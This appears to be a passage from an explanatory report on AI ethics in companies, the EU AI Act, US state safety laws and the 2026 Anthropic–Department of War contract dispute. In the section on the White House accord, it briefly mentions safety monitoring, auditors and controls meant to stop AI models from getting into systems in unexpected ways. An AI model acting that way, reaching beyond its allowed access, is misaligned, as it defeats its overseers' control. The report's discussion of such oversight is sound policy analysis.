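Google and its competitors also employ people to put such principles into practice. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *Owning Ethics*, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and observed meetings and studied documents. *Owning Ethics* calls these people "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, someone who "owns" a task answers for it across departments. One ethics owner gave conference talks, ran workshops, reviewed products and turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for rejecting customers.

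Ethics owners work inside the businesses they are meant to question. Many interviewees justified their work as a way to build better products or avoid losses, and one said that ethics never earns a company money but can save it a lot. An engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". These interviews can't establish how common that is, but they show that people inside the companies recognise ethics washing.

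*Too Big a Word*, a later Data & Society essay by Moss and Metcalf, distinguishes four meanings of "ethics" used in and around technology companies. If a software company sold the haulage company a system that assigns the night runs, each meaning would lead to a different question about it.

| Meaning of "ethics" | Question about the system |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the team complete the tests and documents that its company requires? |
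| Legal risk | Could drivers or a regulator take the company to court over the results? |
| Corporate values | Does the system fit the principles that the company has published? |
| Moral justice | Is it fair that the newest drivers work every Christmas? |

Moss and Metcalf write that the public cares most about moral justice, and that companies' own ethics staff are the least equipped to deal with it. One of these staff might therefore truthfully report that a product had passed its ethics review, and a driver might just as truthfully call it unfair. Moss and Metcalf think that people who want justice from technology companies will probably still need dull internal procedures, such as these reviews, because the procedures establish who must take part and who must answer for the result.

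Another difficulty, which Moss and Metcalf (2020) describe in *Ethics Owners*, is that a company has information about its users but very little about anyone else its products affect, though its ethics owner is supposed to consider those people too. The software company would hear from the dispatchers who use its system long before it heard from the drivers, and it might never hear from the people in the village.

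### Why ethics staff need the law

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that companies' policies, practices and outcomes were "decoupled", meaning that a company could have good policies and people applying them without much effect on its products. Launch dates took priority, ethics was hard to express in the numbers companies use to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. Workers who raised problems took personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

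In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer looked more closely at why products don't change. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies, which ranged in size from about 300 employees to as many as 300,000. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered what the ethics staff did and whether products changed as a result.

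The ethics staff could usually measure a problem but seldom get anyone to fix it. One scientist joined a major product three months before launch and was told that it didn't matter what the team found. An engineer who wanted a social media platform to promote better local civic content met resistance because the product team thought the subject too small to affect its targets. Some interviewees didn't want more power. They thought product managers should make the final decision, since somebody has to weigh fairness against cost and usefulness.

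Appealing to the law worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. Others told product teams how much a lawsuit might cost. One product manager said that without a near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to start fairness work if it made the product do worse on its other goals. So the companies' principles had force mainly where they overlapped with a rule, whereas principles offered in place of rules would need to have force where no rule applies.

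Legal pressure also narrowed the work. Several people said their teams had moved towards compliance and had little time for subjects such as explaining decisions to users. One felt the team now did the right thing for the company and its regulators rather than for the people who would use the product.

Ahlawat and colleagues nevertheless expect regulation to strengthen ethics teams if it sets specific standards and real penalties. They expect much less from voluntary frameworks, which would leave the teams dependent on goodwill. The interviews support this fairly well, but it is still a prediction and rests on the accounts of ethics staff alone. Product managers might have described more changes, or explained why some of the teams' requests were unreasonable.

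### The teams in 2025 and 2026

Jobs on ethics teams have been insecure. In December 2020, Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics research group, after a dispute about a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. It fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews.

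In early 2024 Google broke up the team that checked new projects against its AI principles and moved most of its members to the group that fights abuse of its services. Two years later Google (2026) described its approach to responsibility as "fully embedded" in product development and research. Its yearly report on the subject, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, comes from Richardson and King (2026), the vice presidents who head Google's trust and safety group and DeepMind's responsibility group.

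NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook, planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. In October, Meta laid off some of the staff who did these reviews. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, broke up its small "mission alignment" team in February 2026 and moved the members to other work, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team had promoted the company's aim of making AI benefit everyone.

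Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such changes weaken ethics work. Ethics staff who sit with a product team hear about its plans earlier, which the people in the 2023 interviews wanted, and an automated check can cover products that nobody had time to review. But a reviewer who reports to the product's manager may find it harder to refuse a launch. An automated check mainly finds problems that somebody has already described, so it would probably not flag the Christmas rota unless a person had thought to ask about it.

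### Checking an ethics statement

An ethics statement constrains a company less if management can change it alone. Google's management replaced its principles without asking anyone outside the company. A board could make such changes harder by requiring its own vote, some months' notice, and publication of the old and new wording side by side. A company can also write a promise into its contracts with customers, which it normally can't change alone.

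Ethics statements are also hard to enforce. American courts have mostly refused to let shareholders sue over vague language in codes of ethics, and people harmed by a product usually can't enforce the company's principles either. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive American consumers, and it has punished companies for breaking their own privacy promises. But the promise has to be specific, and a company that openly withdraws it before breaking it has probably deceived nobody. At Google, employees were the most effective enforcers in 2018, but by 2026 they no longer were.

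The most useful evidence that a company applies its ethics statement is a product or contract it stopped because of the statement. Such cases are hard to find because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. A director can ask for a list of the projects that the company refused or changed on ethical grounds in the past three years, with the cost of each and the name of whoever decided. If the list is empty, the company may be unusually careful about what it proposes, but more likely nobody uses the statement to make decisions.

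Google could have added to that list even after the revision. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It told the government that it lacked the resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. With only the official explanation, an outsider would have thought that the review had stopped nothing, and the other companies in the contest had no ethical objection to answer.

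## What changes when ethical principles become legal requirements for AI

A company can drop an ethical principle, as Google did with its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but it has to obey the law. European legislators have turned many of the AI principles published by experts and companies into binding requirements, and some American states have begun to do something similar. A company that meets the requirements may then treat its compliance as proof that its products are ethical. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, on which the European law draws, say that complying with the law is not enough.

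### Lawful, ethical and robust

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society. Smuha, the group's coordinator, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it was asked to write ethics guidelines for AI and to recommend policies and investments. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version in April 2019.

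The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) calls AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. A robust system works reliably and does no accidental harm in the setting where people use it. The summary in the AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* describes each condition as "necessary but not sufficient". According to a passage of the guidelines that *Trustworthy AI* reproduces, obeying the law is not enough because laws may lag behind technology, "can at times be out of step with ethical norms", or may be the wrong tool for some problems.

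The group then listed seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability, and wrote a checklist for companies to assess themselves. It left the first condition, lawfulness, largely to lawyers. Larsson (2021) points out in *AI in the EU* that the guidelines expressly offered no advice on complying with the law, even though they overlapped with existing legislation, and that readers often couldn't tell how such guidelines were meant to fit with the law.

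Some critics thought the group had gone too easy on industry. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. After other members objected, the final text described these only as "critical concerns", and Metzinger called the result ethics washing. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the lawyer Molavi Vasse'i (2019) called the guidelines a "procrastination of effective law enforcement" and argued that enforcing the law had to be the next step.

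### What became of the seven requirements

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for uses it classes as "high-risk", in areas such as hiring, education, credit and border control. It also requires some disclosure, such as telling customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It creates few new duties for most other AI. The Act's preamble describes the seven requirements from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines as non-binding principles and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, but legislators also built much of their content into the rules for high-risk systems.

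| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main form in the AI Act | What the Act left out or made voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A person must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override it and stop it | Whether the people it judges have any choice about it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Requirements on the data that train and test the system, on top of existing privacy law | Little |
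| Transparency | Logs, instructions for the buyer, and a right to an explanation of some decisions | Openness about the provider's business model |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | Involving the people affected; unfairness that breaks no one's legal rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Little, mostly voluntary codes | Nearly all of it |
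| Accountability | Records, a quality management system, complaints to a regulator, fines | Compensation, which remains a matter for other laws |

The ethical requirements that carried over best into law are those that engineers can document. This is reasonable, since a court can't fine a company for failing to benefit future generations unless somebody first defines what that means. But a provider that meets every legal requirement may still have done nothing about the ethical concerns the law leaves out.

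### A hiring tool on its way to market

Suppose a software company wants to sell the haulage company a tool for screening applicants at its European depots. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 and marks people down for any career break longer than six months. Under the Act, the software company is the "provider" and the haulage company, which will use the tool, is the "deployer".

The provider starts by classifying the tool. Annex III of the Act lists uses that are high-risk even when the AI isn't part of a regulated product, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that employment is among them. A listed tool can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory job, such as putting every application into the same format. The provider decides whether its tool qualifies, but it must register the tool and record its reasons, which a regulator can ask to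 see. This tool can't be exempt because it automatically evaluates people's personal characteristics, and a listed system that does so always counts as high-risk.

Legislators classified hiring as a use of AI that affects people's lives enough to deserve special care, and the provider can't reopen that ethical question. But the list of classified uses is organised by kind of use, largely regardless of how unfair a particular system is. It covers software that assigns work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, but may not cover software that gives every Christmas night run to whoever joined last, because a hiring date is arguably neither a behaviour nor a personal trait.

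The provider must then meet a set of requirements, beginning with a system for managing risk. It has to identify how the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and decide for itself whether what remains is "acceptable". The Act limits this work to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving the buyer technical information. The provider therefore has no duty here to consider the objection that no software should be ranking these applicants, since no change in design would remove it.

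Fairness becomes a requirement that the provider examine its data for bias that could lead to discrimination the EU forbids. If more women than men have taken long breaks from work, penalising them could be indirect sex discrimination, which is unlawful in the EU unless the employer can justify it. The examination would probably reveal this problem. It would do less for a man who spent a year nursing his father, if the penalty falls equally on men and women. He has lost an interview for a reason that may have nothing to do with dispatching lorries, but he doesn't belong to a group that the check would show to be disadvantaged.

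The Act does settle a version of Gillard's dilemma between treating people fairly and respecting their privacy. In exceptional cases, providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, extends this permission to companies that use such systems, and to other AI, where it is strictly necessary. A compliance officer at the haulage company could once have argued for either fairness or privacy, but legislators have now weighed the two and set a rule.

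Human oversight is harder to write into a specification. The provider must design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong and overrule it, and the Act mentions people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The haulage company must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. But if that person has 300 applications to review by lunchtime, they will probably accept the scores. The moral question of who answers for rejecting an applicant becomes a check that the tool has an override button and that someone is there to use it.

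### Standards and self-assessment

An engineer can't work out what to build from a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy alone. Harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A regulator who thinks an AI system breaks the law must then overcome that presumption.

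Much depends on what a standards committee writes about bias. If it set a numerical limit on the difference between groups, it would be deciding how much unequal treatment is tolerable, as American agencies did when they adopted the four-fifths rule. It could instead prescribe only a procedure, such as testing for differences and recording the reason for each, and let the provider decide how much is too much. Engineers are qualified to choose a method of measurement, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable. Companies also have more money and staff for taking part in these committees than groups of jobseekers do.

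Next the provider carries out the conformity assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor, known as a notified body. For a hiring tool, the provider itself checks its quality management system, its technical documentation, and whether it has developed the tool as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and keeps the documents for ten years.

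Self-assessment has no step at which somebody without a stake in the sale reviews the career-break penalty, so a provider that thinks the penalty is sensible will record it as sensible. There are still reasonable arguments for self-assessment. Europe doesn't yet have enough qualified assessors, each month spent waiting for one would cost small providers money, and a provider that signs a false declaration risks a fine.

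Finally, the provider puts the CE mark on the tool, the same mark that appears on toys and electric drills. The mark lets the provider sell the tool throughout the EU. With it, the provider declares that the tool meets the legal requirements. A personnel manager could easily think a European authority has tested the tool and found it fair, and a salesperson has little reason to correct the mistake.

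The text of the EU AI Act shows that legislators didn't think conformity proved a system was safe or lawful to use. If a regulator finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk. The preamble also says that classing a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other laws, so the CE mark doesn't settle even whether using the system is legal.

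### What the employer has to consider

The fundamental-rights impact assessment is the step closest to an ethical review. Before using a high-risk system, some deployers must describe how they will use it, who will be affected, what harm those people could suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the regulator.

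A town council that used this tool to hire clerks would have to carry out the assessment, and so would a private company running a public service. Banks must also do one when they use AI to assess people's credit, as must insurers when they use it to price life or health cover. The haulage company is exempt because it is a private business filling its own vacancies. Rejected applicants lose much the same thing in either case, but only the council has to assess the effect on them in writing beforehand. The council doesn't need the regulator's permission to use the tool, and the Act doesn't require it to abandon the tool if the assessment turns out badly.

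The haulage company will probably still need a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law, which covers whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. This is the closest the law comes to requiring the company to consider whether it should use the tool at all. But the company could show that it collects only the data it needs and still be filtering out good dispatchers.

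The Act does give applicants and staff some rights to information. The haulage company must tell its workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system on them, and it must tell applicants that it uses one to help make decisions about them. A rejected applicant can demand a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. The man who nursed his father might learn about the career-break penalty this way, and could then complain to the company or a newspaper even if he has no case in court.

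An AI system can produce equal results between groups and still be unjust. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that recommends each group at the same rate but gives applicants no way to correct mistakes and excludes people with disabilities from its development. The paper is a conceptual proposal and does not test any system. Ahn argues that an organisation should first rule out any use that violates people's minimum rights, and only then compare the remaining options on accuracy and cost. The AI Act follows that order for the uses it bans. For high-risk uses, it assumes that somebody will sell the system and regulates how they do so.

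The law leaves the moral decision about using software to the employer. This is partly deliberate, and there is a good case for it. If officials had to approve every use of software on moral grounds, they would have great power over businesses and little to guide them, as would judges who had to grade companies' values at sentencing. But an employer who relies on the CE mark to settle the moral question has not made that decision.

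### Trustworthy, or acceptably risky

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), which discusses the draft law, that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Commission promised AI that people could trust, then sorted systems by risk and treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable after the required precautions.

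Laux and his colleagues reviewed earlier research on trust, mainly in public bodies that use AI, and found that people's trust in a system depends on much more than risk, including whether they trust the institution behind it and think its procedures are fair. It also varies from one group to another. Experts who judge a risk acceptable can't settle these questions for the people who bear it. Trustworthiness is also a matter of degree and changes as a system is used, whereas a product either has the CE mark or doesn't. Laux and his colleagues therefore feared that people might trust systems that don't deserve it or distrust ones that do.

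A defender of the Act could answer that safety law has always worked this way. An inspector passes a lorry's brakes when the remaining danger is small enough, and nobody expects the certificate to show that the haulage company is honest. On that view, the Commission merely chose a poor word. I think that is right about brakes, where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as harm and a test can measure it.

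It works less well for hiring, because people disagree about what a fair rejection is, and a provider that judges the risk "acceptable" is taking a side in that disagreement.

To get round the difficulty with standards, the same three researchers proposed in a later paper that standards bodies avoid making hard moral choices and instead require providers to test their systems, document the results and publish them. The people responsible for each use could then judge for themselves. The haulage company using the hiring tool, for example, would see how many applicants lose an interview because of a career break, and although it could still ignore the figure, it could no longer claim to be unaware of it.

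### What the law adds

None of this shows that the principles should have stayed voluntary. As law, they also bind the software company's competitors, and a regulator can demand the company's documents. The Act also gives ethics staff in Europe many legal requirements to cite, which is the kind of argument that worked best for the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed.

A company that uses AI in a way the Act bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for breaking most of the other rules are €15 million or 3%. A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for a banned system and €60 million for selling a hiring tool that doesn't meet the requirements. Smaller companies have lower limits.

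The bans also write moral judgements directly into law by deciding whether anyone should use a system at all. One prohibits social scoring, which puts people at an unjustified or unrelated disadvantage because of their past behaviour or personality. Metzinger had wanted social scoring among the red lines in 2019, so here the law went further than the ethics guidelines. Another prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission applies it to recruitment. If the software company added a feature that rated applicants' enthusiasm from their faces on video, no amount of testing or documentation would make it lawful to sell for that purpose in the EU.

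In 2026, the Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Its preamble justifies the ban on ethical grounds, citing harm to victims' dignity, autonomy and private life. But the details of the ban are technical. A provider whose general image generator could foreseeably produce such images breaks the ban only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which regulators will judge partly by the state of the art.

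### When the rules apply

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems a few days before most of them would have started.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
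| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because the standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and the cost of complying was higher than expected. These are good reasons for postponing an inspection regime, but they don't bear on whether a career-break penalty is fair to applicants in the meantime. A provider that knows about the problem in 2026 doesn't need a standard to fix it.

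There is also a grace period. If the software company lawfully sells the first copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An identical tool first sold on or after that date would need the full assessment. The grace period protects companies that invested under the old rules, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

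The Omnibus also weakened a training requirement. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, and a company can meet this requirement by providing an online module, even if staff learn nothing from it.

### Promises become duties in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its rules for the most powerful models began as voluntary commitments from developers. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined the following year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers each developer will test for and the precautions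 it will take if a model proves dangerous.

A California law, SB 53, made such frameworks compulsory from 1 January 2026. Developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and may not punish staff who warn of a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

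Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still delete a pledge, but not quietly, as Google could with its AI principles. The law requires each developer to keep its own promises but largely lets it decide how much risk to accept. A cautious framework therefore creates a heavier legal duty than a lax one, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less.

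The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Legislators could reasonably start with the worst cases, but a developer can comply fully while its model gives bad advice to millions of people one at a time.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's and removed that prohibition. The law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Without the prohibition, it leaves open whether a company should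 release a model at all, much as EU law does for hiring tools.

### The White House accord

At the US federal level, the rules are still promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reported that the signatories were morally bound by it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories.

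The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
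| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| An attempt to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a serious danger, and an outside auditor is more than the EU requires for most high-risk systems. Apart from the auditor, the controls resemble a corporate compliance programme, with its internal standards, monitoring and reports to the board.

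The auditors have no set finish date, and each company sets its own standards. A passed audit will therefore show only that a company follows its own rules, which could be strict or very easy to keep. Readers of the first audit reports should look at the standard before the verdict, and check whether the auditor was free to criticise it. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the companies' minimum standards of January 2027 would be an obvious starting point for the law, so what they write now could matter long after that deadline.

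## Deciding about a use of AI that is lawful but may be wrong

An auditor can check whether an AI company follows its own rules, but not whether its directors should sell a lawful product for a purpose they think is wrong. The directors need a way to decide, and to explain the decision to people who disagree. The best-documented example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Court records include both sides' reasons and many of their emails.

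### Five steps

Suppose a supplier offers the haulage company's American depots a camera system that rates drivers' moods from their faces. The EU generally bans such systems at work, but few American laws address them. The company could decide in five steps.

1. Find out what the law permits, and why. Legislators may have debated a practice and allowed it (a choice), never considered it (a gap), or started on a law and not finished (a delay). A choice made after open debate deserves more respect than silence. For the mood software, most American states have a gap.
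2. Name the people who would bear the harm, and ask whether they had any say. Here they are the drivers, especially those whose faces the software misreads.
3. State the moral reason so that others can test it. "It feels creepy" gives a critic nothing to check. "It marks drivers down for expressions that have nothing to do with their driving, and they can't challenge the score" can turn out to be false.
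4. Compare four options: refusing, limiting the use, disclosing it, and seeking a change in the law. A company can combine them.
5. Record who decided, when, for what reasons and over whose objections, and set a date to look again.

| Option | For the mood software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Don't buy it | Drivers at a rival that buys it are no better off |
| Limit | Use the cameras only to detect drowsiness | A later manager can drop the limit |
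| Disclose | Show drivers their scores and publish the error rate | Drivers who need the job can do little with the information |
| Seek a change in the law | Support a ban in the state legislature | The harm continues until the law passes |

### What the Department asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

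An "any lawful use" term lets the customer use an AI system for anything the law permits. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include this term in every contract through which the Department of War buys AI services. A supplier that signs has made an ethical decision, because it has accepted that the law's limits are good enough, even if officials later relax them.

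On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Department would designate it a "supply chain risk", which shuts a supplier out of sensitive government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, under two statutes.

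### Why the law allows the two uses

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI's capabilities.

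Much of the law on searches dates from when watching everybody would have cost too much, so AI has opened a gap in it. But Congress knows that agencies buy personal data. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop them from doing so without a court order, and the Senate never voted on it. The Department's supporters can argue that Congress chose to allow the purchases, while its critics can argue that Congress has only delayed a decision. A company owes the public a better explanation for overriding a choice Congress made than for filling a gap in the law.

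Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no person involved. No American statute or treaty bans them in general. The main American rule is a Defense Department directive, first issued in 2012, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials clearly thought about the subject, so the lack of a ban looks more like a choice than an oversight. But the Department wrote the directive and can rewrite it, so a contract that allows it "any lawful use" of an AI system lets it set part of the limit on its own conduct.

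The people at risk also differ. Americans under surveillance can vote, but most would never learn they were being watched. A weapon that misidentified its target could kill nearby soldiers, who rarely choose the equipment around them, or foreign civilians, who cannot vote in the United States.

### A moral reason and a reliability reason

Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly on moral grounds and to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought the technology was unreliable. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

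| | Mass domestic surveillance | Fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason | It threatens people's liberty, even if every record is lawfully bought | Without proper oversight, weapons lack the judgement of trained soldiers |
| Reliability reason | Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended | Current models make mistakes that could kill soldiers and civilians |
| Main reason | Moral | Reliability |
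| What would answer it | Legal protection for the people watched | Good test results and working safeguards |

A better AI model weakens the main objection to autonomous weapons but strengthens the main objection to surveillance, because it would combine people's records more thoroughly. A company that gives the same reason for refusing both uses will therefore have trouble when its technology improves.

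The reliability reason is easier to test. The Department already tests each Claude model before using it, so the two sides could have agreed on a trial and an acceptable error rate, perhaps one no worse than a trained crew's. Amodei says Anthropic offered to work with the Department on reliability and the Department did not accept. A supplier that refuses for this reason should say when it will test again, because a weakness in February may be gone by December.

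The moral reason is not yet specific enough to test. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and many people would accept that without agreeing on what it covers. More useful questions are how many people a system would watch, whether a judge must approve, and whether anybody affected could find out and object. Someone who disagrees with Anthropic could then say which answer would change their mind.

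### The Department's case

The Department mainly argues that the government, not Anthropic, should decide. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, while nobody elected Anthropic. Friedman made the same argument from legitimacy about executives. It is strongest in war, when a government may have to act quickly on information that no supplier has. Another company might refuse to let its models help defend a particular ally, and commanders would then have to know which company's rules applied to each tool.

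Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. When an appeals court temporarily let the designation stand in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that such authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

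The Department also argued that a supplier's veto is dangerous. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A ban on autonomous weapons could also lead to deaths, for example if a ship under attack by dozens of drones had to wait for a person to approve each shot.

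These arguments are strong against a supplier that can interfere in an operation, but weaker against one that states its terms beforehand. According to evidence before the California court that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Department has deployed it. The company also cannot see how the Department uses Claude or technically enforce the two exceptions. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei accepted that the choice was the Department's and offered to help it switch. A supplier's refusal to sell for a particular purpose comes close to a veto only if nobody else sells anything as good.

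The argument for leaving the decision to elected government is also weaker for secret surveillance, because voters can't hold officials to account for a programme they have never heard of. And it is at most an argument about who should decide, since officials with the right to make a decision can still make a bad one.

### What other companies accepted

Anthropic chose to limit the use of its product and to disclose the disagreement. Its competitors accepted "any lawful use" terms with softer conditions.

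OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published part of the wording. The Department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data.

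Google's April contract with the Department reportedly includes a statement that its AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google had already dropped its own pledge on weapons.

| Company | Mass domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
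|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms, which the Department rejected | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| OpenAI | Intentional surveillance of Americans prohibited, "consistent with applicable laws" | Prohibited where a law or Department policy already requires human control |
| Google, as reported | Not intended, but no veto | Not intended without appropriate human oversight, but no veto |

OpenAI's surveillance clause may go beyond the law, since it covers the purchased data that worried Amodei, though lawyers could argue over how far "consistent with applicable laws" narrows it. Its weapons clause adds little, because it depends on other rules that the Department can change. Google expresses its view to the customer in its statement but gains little power to act on it. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though OpenAI was a competitor that had just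 won the work.

Anthropic's choice had the same weakness as Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, because the Department could turn to another supplier. But the public refusal may have helped the case for a law that binds all suppliers, since voters and legislators learned from it which uses the Department wanted to keep open.

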